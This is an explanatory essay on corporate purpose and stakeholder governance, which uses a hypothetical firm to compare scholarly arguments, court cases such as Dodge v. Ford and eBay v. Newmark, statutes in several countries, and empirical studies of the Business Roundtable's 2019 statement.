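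Directors who disappoint shareholders may lose their seats. Most supporters of stakeholder governance do not propose to let workers or customers vote for directors or sue them, and courts rarely second-guess a board's business decisions. Bebchuk and Tallarita therefore argue that the usual proposals would make directors less accountable to shareholders without making them more accountable to anyone else. Suppose one firm offers $12 a share for Alder, and another offers $11 and promises to keep the present managers. If managers are allowed to weigh workers' interests, they can recommend the lower bid and cite jobs as the reason. The lower bidder might keep more machinists than its rival, or fewer, because managers' interests have no regular connection with workers' interests.

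This suspicion has some historical basis. Bebchuk and Tallarita note that Martin Lipton, a corporate lawyer, has argued for four decades that harm to other stakeholders is a reason to let directors refuse takeovers, and that he has also proposed five-year terms for directors. His firm, Wachtell Lipton, replied with *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), which restated what the firm saw as a pressing need to abandon shareholder primacy.

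They also fear that stakeholder governance would delay better remedies. Five large American environmental organizations had combined annual budgets of more than $500 million and over 2,000 employees. If their staff came to expect companies to cut emissions voluntarily, the organizations might spend more on persuading executives and less on campaigning for a carbon tax, and politicians would have an excuse to wait.

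The economist Mayer (2020), in *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism*, argues that boards exist to make hard judgments. People weigh kindness against convenience every day, as when deciding whether to do the washing-up, without putting a price on either. Directors who serve only shareholders have to make judgments too, because shareholders differ in how much risk they will accept and how long they will wait. He adds that strict shareholder value requires directors to choose a policy that brings workers and neighbors nothing over one that brings them enormous benefits, if the first earns one more dollar of profit.

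Mayer's example is a good objection to treating shareholder value as the only thing that matters. It is less useful as practical advice, because no forecast of Alder's profits is accurate to within a dollar, and directors who face a near tie can already choose the kinder plan. Bebchuk and Tallarita also reply that they raised the difficulty of these judgments to show that everything would depend on how directors used their discretion, not as a reason to reject stakeholder governance. They expect directors to use that discretion for shareholders and themselves.

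Mayer wants to guide that discretion with a stated purpose. A company would state what it exists to do and measure its progress in suitable units, such as tons of carbon or jobs, without converting them into money. This would make it easier to check whether directors had met each target. If Alder promised to keep 90 jobs in the town and kept 70, everyone could see that it had failed. But separate targets give a board no guidance on which one to miss when it can't meet them all. Mayer also says that where no shareholder owns a large block of shares, the directors must determine the purpose, so they would set the standard by which others judge them.

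In *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Savitt and Kovvali (2022) complain that pressure over share prices and quarterly earnings has distracted business leaders from the health of their companies and of society. Savitt is a partner in Lipton's firm, so he knows this pressure well and has clients who want less of it. But the complaint is about short-sightedness, which Jensen also opposed. Savitt and Kovvali also say that doing nothing should not be an option, though Bebchuk and Tallarita had recommended a good deal of legislation.

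Kovvali later challenged the "stark choice hypothesis", his name for the idea that pursuing stakeholders' interests inside companies hinders government reform. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perils of Reforming Corporate Law to Favor Stakeholders* (2023) contains a reply from two scholars to whom he had attributed this view. Pursuing those interests could also help reform, because a company that has already paid for a river filter has a reason to want a law that makes its rivals buy one. The argument about accountability is stronger and does not depend on this dispute, but it counts only against duties too vague for anyone to enforce. If Alder owed every machinist a year's notice before a closure, a machinist could tell whether he had received it, and sue if he hadn't.

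### Serving shareholders' welfare

Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed in 2018 that companies should keep serving shareholders but stop assuming that shareholders care only about money. In Mayer's summary of their view, shareholders are people who care about their health, communities and descendants as well as their wealth. Friedman had thought that such people could give their dividends to good causes. Hart and Zingales replied that this works badly when a company can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone can repair it afterward. If Alder paid its shareholders the $400,000 a year that its river filter would cost, they couldn't use that money to undo $600,000 of damage to the farms.

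They suggested letting shareholders vote on such policies. Suppose a shareholder values a dollar in someone else's pocket at λ dollars in her own, and holds a fraction s of Alder's shares. The filter costs her 400,000s dollars. It gives everyone else $600,000, less the other shareholders' part of the cost. So she will vote for it if

λ × [600,000 − 400,000(1 − s)] > 400,000s

A woman with 1,000 of the million shares pays $400 for the filter, and others gain $200,400. She will vote for it if she values a stranger's dollar at a fifth of a cent or more. A founder with 20 percent of the shares pays $80,000 and others gain $280,000, so he has to value a stranger's dollar at about 29 cents. Ordinary decency may therefore be enough for such votes to pass when many people each hold few shares.

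That advantage disappears when the same small shareholders decide whether to sell. If investors want a 10 percent return, the filter lowers Alder's value by $4 million, or $4 a share. Suppose the shares trade at $6 with the filter, and a bidder who plans to remove it offers $8. The woman gains $2,000 by accepting. She knows her 1,000 shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so she can take the money without feeling responsible for the river. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift" and recognized it as a problem for their proposal.

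Their rule also protects the machinists only as much as shareholders want to protect them. Shareholders may readily vote against poisoning a river but care much less about wages in a town they have never heard of. Disagreements among shareholders about ethics also bring back some of the conflict that shareholder control was supposed to avoid. Inkpen and Sundaram, however, argue in *The Endurance of Shareholder Value Maximization as the Preferred Corporate Objective* that scholars have overplayed the growing divergence in shareholders' interests.

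### Refraining from exploiting market failures

In essays collected as *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath argued that letting managers seek profit is justified because competition for profit usually leads companies to make what people want at the lowest cost. This justification doesn't apply when a company profits from a market failure, such as pollution it doesn't pay for, a monopoly, or buyers who can't tell what they are buying. Heath therefore thinks managers should seek profit but not exploit market failures, even where the law lets them.

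Under Heath's approach, Alder should install the filter, because going without it saves the company less than it costs the farmers. Alder should tell the water utility about a hidden fault in a pump, and should not lobby for a tariff that keeps out a better foreign pump. It may take customers from a rival by charging less, even though the rival's workers suffer, because such competition benefits buyers. Heath's approach distinguishes undercutting a rival from poisoning a farmer's water, which Freeman's doctrine of fair contracts had no good way to do.

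Heath's approach is less clear about the factory. Moving to a cheaper site is normal competition, so a manager who follows Heath has no general duty to stay. But if Alder used the threat of closure to hold down the pay of machinists whose skills are worth little elsewhere, it would be profiting from an incomplete contract, which economists also count as a market failure. The manager would have to work out how much of the $1 million came from real savings and how much from the machinists' weak position.

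Heath's approach has two further limits. First, real markets have many failures at once, and economists have shown that correcting one while others remain can make matters worse. If Alder alone buys a filter and raises its prices, its customers may switch to a dirtier competitor upstream, and the river will be no cleaner. Second, Heath's standard is efficiency, which gives managers little guidance on fair distribution. He leaves inequality mostly to taxes and public services, which does little for a machinist whose government provides few such services.

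### Rules a board could adopt

| Rule | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Side constraints: seek profit without violating certain rights | A list of rights specific enough to apply | When several plans violate nobody's rights |
| Minimum protections: let no group fall below a set level | A level for each group, and money to pay for it | When the level is vague or directors can lower it |
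| Bargaining: let the groups negotiate | Organized groups, and a known outcome if talks fail | When some people are absent or have no alternative |
| Votes: let the groups elect directors or choose plans | Defined electorates and an agreed number of seats or votes | When majorities shift or outvote the same group every time |
| Weighted measures: score each plan or manager | Agreed weights, and figures that managers can't manipulate | When managers choose the weights or the targets |

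A side constraint can rule out the factory move if Alder has promised the machinists five more years of work, but not if nobody made such a promise. Heath's rule and Goodpaster's principle are both sets of side constraints, the first justified on economic grounds and the second on moral grounds.

Minimum protections go further. Suppose no group may end up worse off than before. Alder could still move, but it would have to pay the machinists $800,000 a year, leaving the shareholders $200,000. If it changed the shifts and paid customers $100,000 for slower deliveries, the shareholders would keep $400,000. The new pump would bring them $100,000 and require no compensation. A board that wanted the highest return after meeting these minimums would change the shifts, and it wouldn't need weights to decide. But a minimum this high would prevent a struggling company from cutting any job unless it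 could afford to compensate the worker, so notice and fixed severance pay may be a more sensible minimum.

Bargaining would also lead to the shift change, but on much worse terms for the machinists. If the board may move the factory without their consent, the shareholders can count on $1 million a year and will accept the shift change only if the machinists make up the $500,000 difference. The machinists would be $1 million better off with the shift change than with the move, so they might agree to give up between $5,000 and $10,000 each in annual pay. If they could veto the move, they would not have to give up any pay. The customers, who took no part in the talks, would get their pumps late in either case.

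Letting stakeholders elect directors raises problems that Bebchuk and Tallarita think nobody has solved. A water utility might know whom it wants on the board, but thousands of farmers who each buy one pump every ten years could hardly hold an election. It is also unclear who would choose a director to represent the climate. If each group had its own directors, the other groups' directors could combine to outvote them. Workers at one factory are the easiest group to organize, which is another reason to treat their claim to a vote separately.

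Some executives' bonuses already depend on weighted measures. Bebchuk and Tallarita warn that executives may steer the choice of targets toward ones they expect to reach anyway. Alder's chief executive might earn a fifth of her bonus for keeping staff turnover below 10 percent when it has been 6 percent for years. The machinists would gain nothing, and her pay would depend less on results.

A board could combine the first two rules with Jensen's. It would discard plans that involve deceit, broken promises or uncompensated harm to outsiders, set aside the money for the minimum protections, and choose the remaining plan that adds most to long-run value. Outsiders could check each step more easily than an overall balance of interests. The machinists would still have no claim to a share of the gains above their minimum, and Freeman would want more for them. They would also need the minimum written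 into a contract or statute, because a board that adopted it voluntarily could drop it when they needed it.

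## Whose interests the law tells directors to serve

An American court would almost certainly allow Alder's board to change the shifts, even though moving the factory would earn the shareholders another $500,000 a year. Many people on both sides of this dispute believe that the law already settles it, because directors have a legal duty to maximize shareholder value. Such a duty would make the board's decision illegal. The belief is most accurate in Delaware when a board is selling the company, and least accurate for the ordinary decisions that take up most of a board's time.

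### Berle and Dodd

Berle began his debate with Dodd in 1931 by arguing that managers hold their powers in trust for the shareholders. He worried about managers who used those powers to enrich themselves. Dodd (1932), in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, shared that worry but denied that companies exist only to make profits for shareholders. He wrote that the law permits business mainly because business serves the community, and that the law already required railroads to charge reasonable rates and treat all customers alike. He also argued that a company is distinct from its members, so its managers are fiduciaries for the institution. If the public came to expect a decent company to look after its workers, managers could spend company money on them without breaching their trust.

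Dodd tested this on gifts to charity. An English judge, Lord Bowen, had ruled in 1883 that directors could be charitable with a company's money only when the company benefited. Yet the New York Telephone Company had reportedly given $233,000 to charity in three years, more than half of it for unemployment relief. A lawyer could defend such gifts as a way to buy goodwill. Dodd pointed out that they buy goodwill only if the public thinks companies ought to be charitable, which was the change in opinion he was describing. He admitted that asking managers to serve groups with conflicting interests might be asking the impossible and might give them dangerous powers. He argued only that the law did not forbid the experiment.

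Berle (1932) replied that he had made much the same argument in 1930, as social theory. But he would not give up the emphasis on shareholders until someone offered "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". He estimated that five to eight million Americans owned shares. Adding people who held securities through savings banks and life insurance, and all their families, he estimated that at least half the country depended on this wealth. Many of them would need it in sickness and old age because the United States had no national pension. Even so, he thought the law might one day give workers, customers and the community a claim on companies' income alongside the shareholders.

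The two men therefore disagreed less about what companies are for than about what had to come first. Public pensions have since weakened Berle's point about savers, but his demand for enforceable duties has held up better. Bebchuk and Tallarita's complaint about accountability is a modern version of that demand.

### Dodge v. Ford

The case people usually cite for a duty to maximize profit predates this exchange. In the year to July 1916, the Ford Motor Company made almost $60 million in profit, and it held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford owned 58 percent of the shares and controlled the board, while the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10 percent. The company had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911, but Henry Ford now said it would pay only the regular dividend of $1.2 million a year. He wanted to build a second plant and an iron smelter. He also cut the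 price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could sell every car it made at the old price. The cut would reduce the year's income by at least $48 million, and the Dodges sued.

Ford's written defense said that lower prices were the better long-term policy for the company. But he had told the press that he wanted to employ more men and help them build up their lives and homes. His testimony also gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money. The trial court ordered a dividend of about $19.3 million and banned the smelter and any further expansion.

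In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend and reversed both bans. The planned building would cost about $24 million, which left nearly $30 million in cash that the company had no good reason to keep. The court observed that "judges are not business experts" and that the expansion might prove profitable. It left wages, working hours and car prices to the directors. They could even build a hospital for their workers, but could not adopt a general plan to benefit mankind at other people's expense. In the opinion's most famous line, the court said that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders".

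So Ford kept his low prices, high wages and new factory. He also received about $11 million of the dividend, while the Dodges received $1.9 million.

Scholars disagree about how much authority the famous sentence in Dodge v. Ford has. Rhee (2023) calls it a gratuitous remark, which is a little unfair because Ford's lawyers had argued that directors' motives were irrelevant and the court needed an answer. But the sentence had little effect on the result. The court let Ford expand even though it doubted his motives, and the idle cash was enough to justify the dividend under an older rule against withholding profits in bad faith. Dodd had already noted in 1932 that "primarily" leaves room for other aims.

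Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, adds that the Dodges had wanted to stop the expansion, so they lost a large part of their case. He argues that Ford had a highly profitable monopoly and needed his workers' cooperation to keep it, which is partly why he paid them so well. Roe explains that Ford could hardly tell a court he was protecting monopoly profits, because that would have damaged the Ford brand. If Roe is right, Ford may have been protecting profits all along, even though this is the best-known case about a businessman who put the public before his shareholders.

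*Dodge v. Ford* does not bind courts in Delaware, and JD Supra reports a dispute over whether it is still the law even in Michigan. The corporate lawyer Berger cites a former Delaware judge's recollection that the case received "scant attention" in the 1960s. Stout and Macey debated whether it belongs among the classic cases in *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (2008). Stout thought it bad law and said no modern jurisdiction follows its supposed rule. Bainbridge answered in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2022) that it was good law in 1919 and still is.

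### The business judgment rule

Even judges who accept that directors must put shareholders' profit first rarely enforce that duty, because of the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision was good for the company. A shareholder who can't rebut the presumption loses, however foolish the decision looks, unless it had no rational business purpose.

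Suppose the retired teacher with 200 Alder shares sues because the board changed the shifts when it could have moved the factory. The directors show the court the figures they studied and say that a closure would have discouraged skilled recruits. They may have overestimated that effect, but the court won't redo the calculation, and she loses. She would have a much better case if most of the directors secretly owned the building that Alder rents, because the rule does not protect directors with a personal interest in the outcome.

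The law professor Todd Henderson, in an abstract posted by Legal History Blog (2007), describes shareholder wealth maximization as a standard of conduct for directors and "not a legal mandate". On this reading, directors should try to maximize shareholder wealth, but shareholders can't necessarily win a lawsuit against a director who fails to do so.

### Revlon and eBay

Delaware's courts scrutinize directors more closely when a company is for sale. In 1985 the investor Ronald Perelman tried to take over Revlon, the cosmetics company. Its board resisted in several ways, including giving shareholders notes (a form of debt) in exchange for some of their shares. According to Financial History (2022), the board then agreed to sell to a friendlier buyer, whose promises included supporting the value of those notes, and Perelman sued.

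The Delaware Supreme Court blocked the deal in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986). The noteholders already had a contract, and directors could not protect them further at the shareholders' expense once an auction had begun. *Revlon in Review* (Terrell, 2024) quotes the ruling's best-known line, that the directors had become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". Directors have this duty when a company is for sale or its break-up has become inevitable.

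If Alder is a Delaware company and its board has decided to sell it, the directors can't turn down $12 a share in cash and accept $11 from a bidder who promises to keep the factory open, if their reason is to help the machinists. Ordinarily, the directors could argue that loyal machinists would raise profits later, but shareholders who sell for cash won't share in those profits. The machinists therefore lose legal protection when a new owner is most likely to change their jobs.

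A dispute at Craigslist, a classified advertising website, tested how openly directors can reject profit when they are not selling the company. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, together held a majority of the shares, and eBay, the only other shareholder, had bought 28.4 percent. The site ran nearly all listings free, charging only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. When eBay launched a competing site in 2007, the two men adopted a poison pill, a plan that threatens to dilute the stake of any shareholder who crosses a set limit. It stopped eBay from buying more shares and from selling its stake as a single block. They also issued new shares on terms that cut eBay's holding to 24.9 percent. Newmark and Buckmaster said they feared eBay would take control after their deaths and end the site's public-service culture.

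In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010), the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, canceled both measures. He found that the two men had wanted to punish eBay for competing. He admired their wish to serve communities, but held that because they had formed a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from another shareholder, they had to promote the company's value for all its shareholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that."

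This is the strongest modern support for shareholder primacy in Delaware, but Chandler did not make craigslist charge for its advertisements. He noted that its owners could preserve its culture as long as they held a majority. He reviewed the poison pill more strictly than an ordinary business decision because directors can use such plans to protect themselves. The directors therefore had to show that it was a reasonable response to a real threat. Under the business judgment rule, he wrote, the court would not question a rational view that higher pay or a charitable gift ultimately benefits shareholders, but Newmark and Buckmaster had made no serious attempt to show any such benefit.

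### The dispute over how to read Delaware law

Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, argued in 2015 that directors must make shareholders' welfare their "sole end", and may help other groups only as a means to it. According to AcaWiki's *The Dangers of Denial*, which summarizes his article, he based this on Delaware law giving only shareholders the power to elect directors, vote on a merger or sue on the company's behalf. In a later article, *Corporate Power Is Corporate Purpose II*, he argued against Lyman Johnson and David Millon, two law professors who hold that directors have broad discretion to temper the pursuit of profit with other values.

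Strine infers whom directors should serve from who has power over them, but this does not strictly follow. Only adults elect a school board, but its members are supposed to serve the children. His reasoning works much better as a prediction of what directors will do, since they usually attend to the people who can remove them. Delaware's judges also support him, having described the directors' duty in terms of shareholders in both *Revlon* and *eBay*. Stout can correctly reply that the duty almost never changes the result of a lawsuit about an ordinary decision.

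They would disagree about a board that openly put workers ahead of shareholders. Suppose Alder's directors wrote in their minutes that keeping the factory open would cost shareholders $500,000 a year forever, that they expected no benefit from it, and that they were doing it because they owed it to the machinists. On Strine's reading this is a breach of duty, and after *eBay* a Delaware judge would probably agree. If the directors made the same decision but mentioned recruitment, they would be safe. This is an uncomfortable feature of the law, because it rewards boards for describing generosity as investment. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise executives to present unprofitable acts of generosity as good for business, which is the reverse of Friedman's advice not to call profitable decisions socially responsible.

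### Statutes that name other groups

By 1991, 28 American states had constituency statutes, which let directors consider workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Delaware is not one of them. Most of these statutes permit directors to consider the other groups but don't require it. Those of Indiana, Iowa and Pennsylvania also free directors from treating shareholders' interests as dominant. New York's statute lists current and retired employees, customers and creditors, but states that it creates no duty to any of them. If Alder were a New York company, its board would have a good argument for accepting the $11 bid, but the machinists could not force it to accept.

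In Britain, section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to act in the way she honestly thinks most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", meaning its shareholders. In doing so, she must "have regard" to the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment, among other things. The Act's official notes call this "enlightened shareholder value". A British Alder could therefore close its factory after its directors weighed what would happen to the machinists, but the directors would break the law if they never considered it. The section makes exceptions for companies formed for other purposes and for creditors' interests, mainly when a company is insolvent or close to it.

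*Companies do not have a duty to maximise their profits* (2011), from the campaigning website Tax Research UK, quotes section 172 in support of its title. It correctly says that the section mentions success, not profit, and that the director's honest judgment counts. But the success has to benefit the shareholders, so directors must consider the machinists' interests while still aiming to benefit the shareholders. The solicitor Southgate explains that directors owe the duty to the company, so it is the company that can sue. A shareholder may sometimes sue on its behalf with a court's permission, but an employee may not.

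India's wording is the most generous to stakeholders. Section 166(2) of its Companies Act 2013 requires directors to promote the company's objects for the benefit of its members, and to act in the best interests of the company, its employees, the shareholders and the community, and for the protection of the environment. The section does not rank these interests, so Jensen's question about trade-offs fully applies. The Act also gives employees and neighbors no right of their own to sue. It allows class actions by members and by people who have deposited money with the company, and a court can fine a director up to 500,000 rupees, a few thousand dollars. In December 2025 India's Supreme Court held that companies' social responsibility includes responsibility for the environment, but the case was a conservationist's petition about power lines that kill a rare bird, the great Indian bustard,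 not a claim against directors for breach of duty.

Delaware took another approach in 2013 by creating an optional form of company, which some AI developers have since adopted. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. At least every two years they must report to shareholders on their progress, but they need not publish the report unless the charter or bylaws require it.

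If craigslist had taken this form, its directors could have defended free advertisements as part of their legal duty, but they would still have had to justify the poison pill. The form protects directors more than it guides them. If someone disputes how they balanced competing interests, the Delaware Code treats them as having done their duty if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Moving Alder's factory, changing the shifts and developing the new pump would all meet this test.

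| Law | What directors may or must do for other groups | Who can go to court about it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, ordinary company | May help them if this could rationally benefit shareholders | The company, or any shareholder on its behalf |
| New York constituency statute | May consider them | Nobody can force directors to consider them |
| UK, section 172 | Must have regard to them while promoting success for shareholders | The company, or a shareholder with a court's permission |
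| India, section 166(2) | Must act in their best interests as well as the shareholders' | The company, members and depositors; the state can prosecute |
| Delaware, public benefit corporation | Must balance their interests against profit and the stated benefit | The company, or shareholders with a large enough holding |

### A duty toward a group and a right held by it

None of the laws in the table makes directors owe a duty to the machinists. Some oblige directors to consider them, but other people decide whether to enforce that obligation. Similarly, if a woman pays her neighbor to feed her cat, he owes that duty to her, not to the cat. She can complain if he forgets, and she can release him from the duty.

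Delaware's statute explicitly provides that directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct affects him or because he has an interest in the public benefit. To sue to enforce the balancing duty, shareholders must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For Alder, 2 percent is 20,000 shares, worth $200,000 at $10 a share. In a listed company worth $10 billion, shares worth $2 million would be enough, which is 0.02 percent of the company. Open Casebook notes that ordinary Delaware companies have no such minimum, so a shareholder with one share can sue on the company's behalf if she meets the other conditions.

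If Alder were a public benefit corporation and closed its factory without considering the town, most of the people able to sue would have gained from the closure. The 100 machinists could together meet the ownership threshold for suing if each bought 200 shares for $2,000. They would then be suing as shareholders, and a machinist who had spent his savings on his house would have to rely on the others.

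Shareholders' access to court narrowed in 2025. In March, Delaware made it harder for them to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, and limited the company records they can inspect. In May, Texas allowed listed companies to require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of the stock before suing on the company's behalf. These changes give directors and controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits by smaller investors, but they don't extend directors' duties to anyone new, and workers and neighbors gain nothing from them.

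Workers do have enforceable rights outside company law. A federal statute of 1988 requires most American employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before closing a plant, and workers who don't get it can sue for back pay. The machinists could sue without owning shares or proving what the directors were thinking. The notice period is short, and the statute doesn't prevent the closure, but the right to notice is clear and enforceable, as Berle asked, and shareholders cannot vote to remove it.

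## What happens when companies promise or are required to serve stakeholders

Alder's board may lawfully change the shifts to spare its machinists, but that freedom does little for them if directors never use it. To find out whether directors do, some researchers have followed companies whose chief executives publicly promised to serve all stakeholders. Others have studied the American states that let directors consider workers' interests, or compared German companies with and without workers on the board.

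### The Business Roundtable's promise

On August 19, 2019, the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed the Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*, which committed them to all their stakeholders. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had said in 1997 that the "paramount duty" of managers and directors was to the stockholders. Newspapers called the new statement a turning point.

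The 2019 wording differed less from the Roundtable's earlier position than the headlines suggested. In 1997 the Roundtable had already recommended treating workers and customers well for the sake of shareholders' long-term interests. In 2019 the signatories added that boards "must remain firmly committed" to their fiduciary duties to shareholders, and that the long-term interests of all stakeholders are "inseparable". An executive who believes this never has to choose between the machinists and the shareholders, so we can't tell from her promise what she would do if she had to choose.

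Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive had approved it and the board had not. Boards usually vote on important matters, such as a merger or a change of strategy, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the executives did not expect to change much.

The main weakness is that 125 companies did not answer. If all of their boards had voted to sign, 73 percent of the companies would have had board approval. So many approvals are unlikely, because a company whose board had approved the promise would have had good reason to say so. But an executive might also have signed without a board vote because she thought her company already treated everyone well. JPMorgan, whose chief executive chaired the Roundtable at the time, told its shareholders that it had followed the statement's principles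 before publication. If so, the promise may have been sincere, but it did not give JPMorgan's workers anything new.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, then read more than 600 documents from the 128 listed American companies that had signed. Over two years, 105 of these companies revised their governance guidelines, which set out how the board should work. Only nine changed their wording on corporate purpose, and 57 kept wording that told directors to serve shareholders and named no other group. Apple revised its guidelines on the first anniversary of the promise and kept a sentence about looking after shareholders' long-term interests. Shareholders of 26 companies proposed steps for carrying out the promise. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and none accepted that signing required any change. Bebchuk and Tallarita also found no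 company that tied directors' pay to how its stakeholders fared.

According to Fortune (2021), the Roundtable replied that its position was consistent with existing law and did not require companies to change their bylaws or guidelines. This is a fair point about the documents, because almost 70 percent of the listed American signatories are Delaware companies, and their lawyers would probably have advised them to keep the references to shareholders whatever the executives intended. The documents are good evidence that the signatories did not give up shareholder primacy, but weaker evidence of how the companies treated people, since Alder could make its casting machines safer without rewriting its guidelines.

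### How the signatories behaved

In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) compared the conduct of 141 listed signatories with that of 3,961 other listed companies in 2018, the year before the promise, and in 2020, the year after it. The signatories were unusually large, so Raghunandan and Rajgopal gave more weight to the other companies that resembled them in market value, profitability, debt and other respects, until the two groups matched on average. They measured conduct by each company's penalties of more than $5,000 for breaking federal law.

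Signatories were 21 percentage points more likely than the matched companies to have at least one violation in a year. The gap was 14 points for labor violations and 11 points for environmental ones. The signatories' carbon emissions were no lower than the other companies' and were higher on some measures. None of these gaps narrowed after the promise.

Part of the difference in violations could arise because some companies have more workplaces. Suppose every factory has a 1 percent chance of a penalty in a given year. A company with 20 factories then has an 18 percent chance of at least one penalty, and a company with 100 factories has a 63 percent chance, even though its factories are no worse. Raghunandan and Rajgopal got similar results when they matched companies by number of employees, which makes this explanation less likely without ruling it out. The absence of improvement is better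 evidence about the promise, because a company with many factories had them in both years. But the period was short and included the first year of the pandemic. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found no improvement when they added 2017 and 2021, but they accept that later years could look different.

*CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) reached a more favorable conclusion. It used ESG scores, a rating firm's grades of companies on environmental, social and governance matters. In 2019 the signatories already had higher scores than other companies for their treatment of employees and communities, and signing predicted further improvement in both. Signatories were also slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

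The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating firms scored the signatories higher, but they cite research, some of it their own, showing that such scores mostly reflect how much a company discloses, not how well it behaves. Alder might improve its score by publishing a long safety report while its injury rate stayed the same. Dammann and Lawrence answer that this doesn't matter for their purpose, because investors who care about the scores want to predict them. That is a good answer for investors but not for a machinist. Leaving Russia is harder to fake, but the difference was slight, and leaving costs much less for a company that does little business there.

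Dammann and Lawrence argue that executives who already hold the values in a public promise are more willing to sign it, because breaking it could make them look dishonest. If so, a signature helps investors identify companies that will treat people better, but it need not cause the better treatment. In 2025, the Business Roundtable and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, reported that the Roundtable's member companies paid significantly more than other companies in over 80 percent of roles, and that their workers were about 20 percent more likely to win promotion. These figures can't show that the promise raised anyone's pay either, because they include no comparison with the years before 2019. They also cover the association's members, which are not exactly the same companies as the signatories.

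### What directors did with permission to consider workers

Many American states have gone beyond corporate promises by passing constituency statutes. The sale of a company is a good test of these statutes, because a new owner may cut jobs, close plants or take on debt that endangers existing lenders. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2022) examined more than 100 sales made under constituency statutes to private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually a lot of borrowing.

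Directors used their bargaining power to obtain gains for shareholders, executives and themselves, but generally nothing for anyone else. A small minority of the contracts contained some protection for stakeholders, but as ProMarket's *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargained* (2020) explains, those stakeholders had no right to enforce it. For example, if Alder's buyer wrote that it "intends" to keep the factory in town and then closed it a year later, neither the council nor the machinists could sue.

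Workers and suppliers may have needed less help from directors if their contracts already protected them. Some employees are entitled to severance pay, and some suppliers to a fee if a customer cancels an order. In a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020), Bebchuk and his co-authors reply that legislatures passed the statutes because they thought such contracts did not protect people well enough, which is a good reply to anyone who defends the statutes. The study's main limitation is that it covers what directors negotiated, not what happened to the workers later. Some buyers may have kept everyone on without promising to.

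The statutes' wording seems to have mattered little. Connecticut required directors to consider stakeholders until 2010, when it changed "shall" to "may". Bebchuk and Tallarita report that they and Kastiel found no difference between the choices of directors who had to consider stakeholders and directors who merely could. Requiring directors to balance several interests may likewise change little in public benefit corporations, where directors answer only to shareholders. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of the statutes in the study made a public benefit part of the company's own charter.

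### Why the same statutes may have increased innovation

Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk found that constituency statutes had a large effect on companies' patents. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups change over the same years. Suppose companies in a state that passes a statute go from 10 patents a year to 14, while similar companies in other states go from 10 to 12. The researchers would attribute only the extra two patents to the statute, because the other companies show what would probably have happened without it. MIT News reports that companies covered by a statute produced more patents, and that other inventors cited each patent at least 6.3 percent more often. Citations are a common measure of a patent's influence.

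Writing for the World Economic Forum (2015), Kacperczyk explained that directors who are allowed to consider workers and communities are more likely to take risks and think long-term. Breakthroughs take years, and an engineer who expects to lose her job if a project fails will propose safer ones. Using the same method as earlier research, Lu and Wei (2024) found in *Stakeholder orientation and product market performance* that sales growth rose by 1.7 percent in companies covered by a statute, and that the effect was stronger in those that relied more on labor.

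The method works only if companies in the two groups of states would have changed in the same way without the statutes. But many states adopted them during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s, often alongside other laws that made takeovers harder, so some of the extra patents may have come from those laws. Even if the constituency statutes caused the whole increase, they may have done so by protecting managers from takeovers rather than by leading them to give more weight to stakeholders.

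*Stakeholder Orientation and Accounting Conservatism* (Radhakrishnan, Wang and Wang, 2017) found that companies covered by a statute became less cautious in their accounts. Cautious accounts record likely losses promptly but gains only once they are certain, which reassures lenders. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think stakeholders demanded less caution because they were less afraid that shareholders would take advantage of them. A similar doubt applies to this explanation, since managers might also have become less cautious because they felt safer in their jobs.

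The findings on innovation and company sales can both be true. Suppose Alder wants to spend $300,000 a year for five years on a new kind of pump. Its profits will fall during that time, and a bidder might take advantage of a low share price to buy the company and replace the managers. If the directors can cite the machinists' jobs as a reason to refuse the bid, they run less risk in starting the project. Alder may then get more patents, and perhaps more secure jobs, even if nobody on the board cares about the machinists.

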